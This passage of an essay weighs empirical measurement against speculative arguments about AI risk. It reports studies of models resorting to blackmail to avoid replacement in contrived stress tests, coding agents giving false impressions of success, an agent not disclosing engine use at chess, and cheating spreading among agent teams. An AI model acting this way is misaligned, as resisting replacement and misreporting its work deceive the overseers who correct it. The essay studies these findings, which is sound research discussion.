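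People who favour measurement can fairly reply to some of this that arguments about the future can also be wrong, and that their errors are much harder to detect. Someone who would predict disaster just as confidently whether the cheating rate was 60%, 4% or zero isn't basing the prediction on the rate and shouldn't cite it. A government can also act early and still use measurement, for example by setting limits that tighten or relax as results come in.

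The complaint about contrived tests is harder to answer. Anthropic's researchers once put models in invented situations where a model could avoid being replaced by resorting to blackmail. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, one of them explains that the team closed off other options until the harmful one looked best, though the model could always have accepted being replaced. Another replies to critics that the team had prominently described this as a stress test, not normal use. Like a single incident, such a result shows what can happen but not how often. Anthropic describes more recent simulated failures as "early warning signs" for developers to measure and fix before they give agents more authority. That seems the right way to treat them, provided someone does measure them.

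### Worries that became tests, and tests that changed worries

Transluce's study began with a blog post in which Ryan Greenblatt described coding agents that create a false impression of success. The team turned part of his complaint into two definitions and a grading procedure. Without the post, they might not have known what to look for.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* shows why the second stage was worth doing. It acknowledges that its observations come from using agents on unusually difficult, hard-to-check work, often for long periods without supervision, which probably makes misbehaviour both more common and more visible. Someone who uses agents this way can easily find them alarming even though severe cases occur in about 2% of SWE-chat sessions. If more people start using agents this way, that impression may even predict future behaviour better than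 the SWE-chat figure does.

Hoang's chess experiment, by contrast, began with a model that appeared dishonest and ended with a question about what the instructions meant. For a reader who still worries about Astra, its failure to disclose that it used the engine is a stronger reason for concern than the use itself, and examining that failure requires a different test.

Vaid's results changed the worry about cheating more than they reduced it. Researchers had mostly treated cheating as a trait of a single model, to be measured with the model working alone. On that view, a company could pick the agent with the lowest score and run a thousand copies. After these experiments, it also needs to know what the copies can read about one another's work, and what happens after the first bad patch is accepted. The experiments also suggest trying warnings from honest agents. In one experiment, a single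 cheater led 61 of 80 teammates to cheat when nobody objected. That number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted one warning, and to two when there was a second warning.
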